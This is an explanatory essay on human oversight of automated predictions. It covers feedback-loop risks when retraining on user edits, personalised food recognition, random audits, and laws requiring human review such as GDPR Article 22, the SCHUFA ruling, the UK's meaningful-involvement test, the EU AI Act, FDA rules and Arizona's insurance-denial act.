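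When the researchers retrained the model on all of this feedback, the share of falls it detected dropped from 80% to 41%. It also raised fewer false alarms, so a wearer would have thought her watch was improving.

Yasmin and colleagues then retrained the model on about a fifth of the feedback. They grouped similar movements and chose the most abrupt ones from each group so that walking and sitting didn't dominate. With this selection, the share of falls detected rose from 80% to 88%. In a live test, retraining the whole model raised the average F1 score from 0.73 to 0.91. A method that required less computation and adjusted only part of the model scored 0.71, slightly worse than no retraining.

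These gains are less certain than the damage. The study had only ten participants, the falls in the original training data were simulated, and the researchers chose how much feedback to keep by comparing results on the same data set they used for training. Selecting the feedback stops false alarms from overwhelming the falls, but it can't supply examples of falls the watch missed.

Overall accuracy can rise while a particular bias grows, so a company that looks only at accuracy can miss the bias. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) describes an image classifier that labelled part of its own new training data through 90 rounds of retraining. It had a small bias towards labelling too many images as dogs, which grew by 0.8% when it labelled four fifths of the new images and by 0.3% when it labelled half. Its accuracy improved in both cases because the training set grew tenfold.

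### Learning one person's habits

Using edits to personalize suggestions is safer, because a mistake affects only the person who made it. Personal suggestions can also draw on information that isn't in the photograph. *Personalized Classifier for Food Image Recognition* (Horiguchi, Amano and colleagues, 2018) studied a Japanese food diary whose users recorded pork, beef and chicken curries that look the same in pictures. Of the 348 people who had logged these curries at least five times, 42% recorded only one kind. For them, past entries are a better guide to the meat than the photograph.

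The app turns each photograph into a list of numbers, then compares it with an average for each of 213 common foods and with every food the user has logged. It multiplies the similarity to the common foods by 0.85, so the user's own history counts for more. Suppose a photograph of fried cubes has a similarity of 0.90 to the average for chicken and 0.80 to a photograph that the user once corrected to tofu. Chicken then scores 0.765 and tofu 0.80, so the app suggests tofu. A single correction can therefore change what the app suggests, without any retraining.

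The researchers tested this by replaying the first 300 foods logged by each of 923 users. A general classifier was right about 20% of the time throughout. The personal classifier was right for 31.4% of the first 50 foods and 40.2% of the last 50. Accuracy was low partly because the suggestion had to match the user's own label exactly, so "coffee" counted as wrong for "black coffee", and partly because the software is old. Most of the improvement over time came from foods outside the 213 common ones, where accuracy rose from 16.1% to 29.0%. For the common foods, it rose only from 55.1% to 58.4%.

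Past entries can also cause errors. After one user logged a mixed salad, the personal classifier labelled a later Caesar salad as a mixed salad, although the general classifier had identified it correctly. The method also cannot discard old entries, so it adapts slowly when a user changes her diet. *Personalized Class Incremental Context-Aware Food Classification for Food Intake Monitoring Systems* (2025) criticises earlier personal classifiers for ignoring when, where and how often people eat a food. Time of day might well help distinguish a user's breakfast yoghurt from her evening dip.

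Horiguchi and colleagues treated every user's label as true. They cite an earlier check in which a dietitian examined random samples from people who had kept a diary for two weeks and found fewer than 0.5% of labels wrong. This is encouraging evidence that users name foods correctly. But if the dietitian judged from the photographs, she could have caught only labels that didn't fit the picture, and would have missed errors such as tofu labelled as chicken.

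Personalisation can help some people much more than it helps on average. In *Smartwatch-Based Eating Detection*, adding a person's own recordings to the training data raised the average F1 score only from 0.82 to 0.84, but the scores of the two people for whom the general model worked worst rose by 0.08 and 0.11. A company that looked only at the average might decide that personal models weren't worth the effort.

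Training a model on one person's data alone is usually a mistake. *From Lab to Real World* explains that such a model may fail when the person does something slightly differently, such as walking more slowly. It recommends starting with a general model and adapting it with a little of that person's data.

### What a random audit adds

The company can find its true error rate by checking a random sample of meals, including the ones nobody edited. Suppose it has 200 meals weighed and finds errors in 40, or 20%. The margin of error at 95% confidence is

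1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 200) = 0.055

The true rate is therefore probably between 14.5% and 25.5%, well above the 8% estimated from the edits. Halving the margin of error would require auditing 800 meals. Wrong amounts would also be about as common as wrong names in the audit, whereas three quarters of the edits were to names.

The app has to choose which meals to audit as people log them, because food can't be weighed after it's eaten. It could let users finish their entries, including any corrections, and only then ask them to weigh the food before eating it. The auditors can then see what users would normally have saved. Users would have fixed about 12 of the 40 wrong meals, a catch rate of 30%, although with so few errors the true rate could be anywhere from 18% to 45%.

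Some people will refuse to weigh their food, and those who agree may keep more careful diaries than those who refuse. Joyce and colleagues note that people tend to change what they eat when they have to record it, especially when recording takes more work. The company should report how many people refused, and it shouldn't tell anyone about the audit until the food is on the plate.

The weighed meals are also the right test for a new model. If the company tested its old model against the edited diary, the model would agree with all 920 unedited entries and score 92%, although it was right only 80% of the time. A perfect model would agree with only the 840 true entries and score 84%, so the company would keep the old model.

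Berzak, Huang and colleagues measured this effect in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016), using software that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. Trained students labelled 360 sentences from scratch, and others corrected the software's labels for the same sentences. One program was 95.3% accurate when measured against the labels made from scratch but 97.6% accurate against its own corrected output, which made its error rate look about half as high. It also scored 96.4% against the corrected output of another program, perhaps because the two made some of the same mistakes. The students had months of practice, so ordinary users in a hurry would probably miss more errors.

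The strength of this effect varies. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) compared labels people gave with and without seeing a machine's proposal first. The proposals clearly influenced people in some collections of images, including one of kitchen objects, but had little or no effect in another. A food company can run the same comparison with little extra work by leaving the name blank for a small random share of dishes.

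Some of the audited meals can also serve as training data. Saeed, Spathis and colleagues (*Learning under Label Noise through Few-Shot Human-in-the-Loop Refinement*, 2024) trained models on unreliable labels from wearable devices, then adjusted the models with a few expert corrections, which improved accuracy by up to 19%. A few reliable labels may therefore help more than many doubtful edits. But the company has to keep the meals it trains on separate from the ones it tests on.

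### Before an edit changes the shared model

The company should store the app's original answer next to each edit, along with the version of the model that produced it and whether the user opened the entry. Without the original, the company can't work out which version made which errors, or remove a batch of bad edits later. Horiguchi and colleagues point out that replacing the underlying network means processing all of a user's old photos again, which is another reason to keep the photos if users agree.

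Personal and shared models should stay separate by default, as they do in Horiguchi and colleagues' design. An edit should reach the shared model only after further checks.

One such check is to wait until several users make the same change. If 8% of renamings are wrong and users err independently, two people who agree will both be wrong less than 1% of the time. This works for things many people can see, such as a canteen dish or the calories printed on a packet of soya yoghurt. But Beck and colleagues warn that agreement can overstate accuracy when everyone has seen the same suggestion. If an app suggests "180 g" for a bowl of rice and ten people accept it, they probably all relied on the app's figure.

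Agreement is much less useful for a home-cooked meal, because only the cook knows what is in it. Strangers often disagree even about what a photograph of the meal shows. *A feasibility study to assess Mediterranean Diet adherence using an AI-powered system* reports that the inexperienced people who labelled its training photographs agreed only 64.7% of the time.

Counting agreement also requires a shared vocabulary. Users of Horiguchi's diary could invent names, and they invented 97,457 of its 99,314 labels. The research app in *FoodLogAthl-218* makes users choose from about 1,400 common Japanese meals and 140,000 other items. This makes edits easy to compare, but users whose dish is missing have to pick something similar, and several of them may pick the same wrong item.

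A company needs separate consent to reuse corrections for training, because a woman who corrects an app's entry for her lunch hasn't agreed to let the company train on her photograph. The app can ask her once, explain what it will share, and work just as well if she refuses. Joyce and colleagues suggest that people may accept image-based methods more readily if they can review or delete their pictures.

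A user should also be able to change her mind about sharing her data, which is easier with a personal model. Horiguchi and colleagues' software can drop a user's records without retraining. Once a shared model has learned from her photographs, deleting them doesn't remove their influence, so the company should ask before it trains on them. If only some users agree, their meals may differ from everyone else's. The random audit should therefore include people who refused to share their edits for training but are willing to have a meal checked.

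## Where the law requires a human check

A company that audits its outputs can send the ones likely to be wrong to a person. Lawmakers have instead mostly chosen cases by how a decision affects someone, so a lender has the same duties whether its software's prediction that an applicant won't repay is 99.9% certain or just a guess.

| Output | Confidence | With a threshold of 80% | Under EU and UK data protection law |
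|---|---|---|---|
| Film recommendation | 95% | No check | No check required |
| Fried cubes labelled as chicken | 74% | Check | No check required |
| Loan refused | 60% | Check | A human check or other safeguards |
| Loan refused | 99.9% | No check | A human check or other safeguards |

The cost formula and these laws lead to different decisions about the tofu and the confident refusal. Weighting errors properly narrows the gap, because a lender that gives a lot of weight to wrongly refusing someone will review more refusals. But whatever the weight, the cost formula drops the check above some level of confidence, and these laws have no such cut-off.

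### Article 22 and the credit score

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for a person or affect her in a similarly significant way. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with her, a law authorises it or she explicitly consents. If the company relies on the contract or her consent, she can demand human intervention, give her side and contest the outcome. The conditions are stricter for health data and other sensitive information.

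In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's highest court made it much harder to avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having software produce a score and leaving the decision to someone else. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but called the factors and their weights a trade secret. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

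The Court applied three conditions. First, there must be a decision, and the Court held that the term is broad enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. Second, the decision must be solely automated, which nobody disputed for the score. Third, it must significantly affect the person. The German court had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score is low. The score was therefore a decision in its own right, even though it was the bank that refused the loan.

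The judges also had a practical reason. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders use the scores. The Court did not specify what percentage of the time lenders must follow a score for it to count as a decision. By this reasoning, a score that loan officers weigh against payslips and often overrule would probably not count. A company that sells scores should therefore find out how often its clients overrule them.

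Breaking Article 22 can lead to large fines. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the Dutch regulator found that Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers suspected of fraud or with low customer ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. The violation doesn't depend on how accurate the software was. Uber has appealed. Biçer (2026), in *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions*, reports that the company calls the fine disproportionate and says people now take part in these decisions.

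The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that a company could then automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it.

### The British test of meaningful involvement

Britain has already rewritten its version of the article. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Companies may now automate most significant decisions if they tell the person affected, let her respond and contest the decision, and give her access to a human who can intervene. Automating decisions that use health data or other sensitive information still requires either explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contractual or legal ground.

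The same Act sets a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human the *opportunity* to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would pass this test but fail the ordinary one if an official had that opportunity and never used it. Police can withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but somebody must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

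The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has drafted criteria for "meaningful" human involvement. According to its *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should understand the system and its limits, consider the relevant data and have the authority to change the outcome. The reviewer has to check every decision this way before it takes effect. Spot checks aren't enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as meaningful involvement either.

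Many employers fail this test without realising it. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of the employers the regulator engaged with believed their recruitment software only supported decisions. In one case study, the software marks each applicant red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review everyone, but she concentrates on the greens and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, although she clicked the button. Successful and rejected applicants for the same job can therefore go through legally different processes.

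### A review band under these rules

A review band deliberately creates the same split between decisions that a person reviews and decisions that are fully automated. The insurer looking for duplicate claims sent those with scores between 0.01 and 0.90 to an examiner and refused any with higher scores without human review. Under the ICO's criteria, those refusals are solely automated.

Refusing a £100 physiotherapy claim may not count as a significant decision, but the ICO lists denial of insurance among the effects to consider. If it does count, offering an appeal isn't enough, because the claims contain health data. A person has to consider each refusal unless the insurer meets one of the special conditions.

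By the cost formula, that can cost more than it saves. Refusing 100 claims with a score of 0.95 costs the insurer £50, while sending them to the fallible examiner costs about £1,050. Her review is worthwhile only if a wrongful refusal does at least £221 of harm, more than twice the earlier estimate of £100, which included the patient's trouble.

Since the insurer can't drop the check, it should improve it. If the examiner can always settle whether the patient came twice with a £3 call to the clinic, the check breaks even at £60 of harm per wrongful refusal. The insurer can still use confidence scores to decide which claims she sees first and how long she spends on each, as long as she gives every claim more than a glance.

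The tofu is the opposite case. No law obliges the app to ask about the fried cubes, although the question is well worth asking.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act also classifies software as high-risk based on its purpose. The category covers certain uses, such as screening job applicants, assessing credit or identifying people by their faces, and software in certain regulated products, including many medical devices. Makers of high-risk software must design it so that people can oversee it. *Article 14* requires that these people be able to disregard or reverse an output, decide not to use the system in a particular situation, and halt it with a "stop" button or something similar.

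The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the start dates for the high-risk duties have moved to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 14 also deals with automation bias, but only by requiring awareness of it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says overseers must "remain aware of their tendency to over-rely" on the system, and warns that traditional compliance tests can't easily address such requirements. An employer can document awareness with a training certificate, but the certificate is weak evidence that a reviewer will resist the bias. The physicians in the Pakistan trial had 20 hours of training and still did worse with flawed advice. It is even harder to show that a particular reviewer gave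 in to the bias, because usually nobody knows what she would have decided without the machine.

For biometric identification, the Act goes further and forbids acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. As with Detroit's three sign-offs, the second person adds little if she compares the same two photographs. If each examiner mistook one stranger in 1,000 for the person sought, about 1,000 people in a database of a million would fool the first examiner. Only about one of them would also fool the second if her mistakes were unrelated to the first's, but all 1,000 would if she made the same mistakes.

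The rule, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also has a large exception. It doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats two checks as disproportionate. A country could therefore drop the second check for police searches, the use that led to the known wrongful arrests in the United States.

### Health apps in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent to Article 22. For health software, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) looks mainly at what the maker intends the software to do. Federal law and the agency's guidance, revised in January 2026, divide such software into three groups.

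General wellness products encourage a healthy lifestyle and make no claim to diagnose or treat a disease. The FDA doesn't review low-risk ones before sale.

Some decision support software for health professionals is also not regulated as a medical device. To qualify, the software must work from medical information, such as a patient's records, and not analyse medical images or signals from the body. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software. The law leaves this software unregulated because a professional can check its recommendations. That puts a lot of trust in the professional, given how often doctors accept wrong advice that they could have checked.

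Most other software intended to diagnose or treat disease is a medical device, and the FDA regulates it according to risk.

| App | Likely category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Calorie counter | General wellness | It supports healthy eating and makes no medical claim |
| Irregular rhythm alert | Regulated device | It analyses a signal from the body for signs of a disease |
| Insulin calculator for patients | Regulated device | It guides treatment, and its user isn't a health professional |

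The same food recognition software can therefore change category when its maker adds insulin dose suggestions, even if its accuracy stays the same. The potential harm also changes, because misidentifying a sugar-free cola would only make a food diary's total wrong, but with dose suggestions it could lead to a dangerous injection. But regulating a product as a device doesn't mean that a person checks each output before it reaches the user. The FDA assesses evidence about the product as a whole, and the maker still has to design the check that the woman makes before she injects.

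Device makers may want to improve a device using corrections from its users, but a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new FDA review. The FDA lets them apply in advance with a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the intended changes, how the company will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without another application.

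A dosing app could plan to retrain its food classifier every quarter and release the new version only if it passes a fixed test on weighed meals. The plan wouldn't cover other changes, such as recommending doses for a new group of patients.

### Insurance denials in Arizona

Some American states require a human check for particular decisions. The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) requires a health insurer's medical director to individually review every refusal of a claim or prior authorisation request on grounds of medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The director must use independent medical judgment and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source". The law applies from the end of June 2026.

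The Act doesn't mention AI, though an earlier version of the Arizona bill would have banned using AI to refuse claims on medical grounds. The final wording is broader in one way, because a director can't simply adopt a nurse's or a contractor's recommendation either. It is also more permissive, because software may still recommend a refusal and the director may agree. *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026), by the Arizona Medical Association, the doctors' group behind the bill, describes the Act as prohibiting insurers from using AI as the final decision-maker.

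The requirement covers only refusals on medical grounds. Software can't make those without a medical director, even when its prediction is almost certain, but it can approve a treatment however uncertain the prediction is. This protects patients from wrongful refusals, the error that harms them most directly, and leaves insurers to decide how to check approvals. Our insurer could still reject a duplicate physiotherapy bill without asking its medical director.

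Arizona already required a licensed medical director to explain and sign refusals of prior authorisation, according to an Arizona Legislature (2025) summary. The new Act adds a duty to exercise independent judgment but sets no minimum review time. A director with 200 refusals to review in a seven-hour day would have about two minutes for each.

### Do these laws protect anyone?

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies on government algorithms and compared their assumptions with research on how people use automated advice. The policies rely on officials to notice and override bad outputs, but the research suggests that people mostly can't do this reliably. An agency can then answer criticism of flawed software by pointing to the official who approves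 each decision, even though that official catches few of the errors.

Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm for a given decision, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then be able to review the plan and reject it.

Defenders of mandates reply that, as well as catching errors, a mandate is meant to make somebody responsible for the decision and give the person affected a way to challenge it. Without the SCHUFA ruling, OQ might have had nobody to demand an explanation from.

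Green's evidence applies more to approval than to appeal. An official who approves refusals often has only the information the software had. Someone who appeals can bring new facts, such as a payslip or a missing medical record, so whoever hears the appeal doesn't have to spot the error unprompted. But if a lender wrongly refused 100 people and they appealed as often as people refused by Medicare's private insurers, only 11 or 12 would have their refusals reviewed. A reviewer who caught 60% of the errors before the refusals were issued would help 60 of them.

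The argument about responsibility is weaker if the reviewer is only a "moral crumple zone", blamed for errors they had no time or authority to prevent. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, accepts that oversight is unreliable but thinks regulators and researchers focus too much on one person and one machine. She argues that good oversight also depends on reviewers' relationships with colleagues, developers and the people their decisions affect. This is plausible, because colleagues who compare notes might notice a failing system that each of them missed alone, but her essay does not test the theory.

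### What counts as proof

Regulators have begun to look for evidence that reviewers do more than approve a system's output. The ICO wants companies to record how a person took part in each decision. In 2019, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), it wanted companies to watch for reviewers who routinely agreed with the system and couldn't show that they had genuinely assessed its outputs. Those reviewers' decisions might count as solely automated. Reviewers also had to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding the system.

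Frequent agreement is a reasonable warning sign, but it proves little by itself. If 2% of a system's outputs are wrong, a perfect reviewer agrees with it 98% of the time. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors and overturns 1% of the correct outputs agrees 97.8% of the time, as does one who overturns one output in 46 at random. A company that set a target for disagreement could make things worse, because reviewers might meet it by overturning correct outputs.

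Better evidence would be the share of deliberately planted errors that the reviewer catches, and a record of what the reviewer consulted besides the score. The ICO's draft criteria cover the reviewer's training, authority and attention, but not the share of errors caught. A company could document all three for a reviewer who misses most errors.

British rules may become more specific, because the government can define by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the ICO must also write a code of practice that courts will have to take into account, and that the code isn't expected to take effect until 2027. In the EU, McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that nobody has explained how companies should provide the required oversight or how regulators will enforce it. The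 delay of the EU requirements to December 2027 at least gives companies time to test their reviewers by planting errors and seeing which ones they catch.
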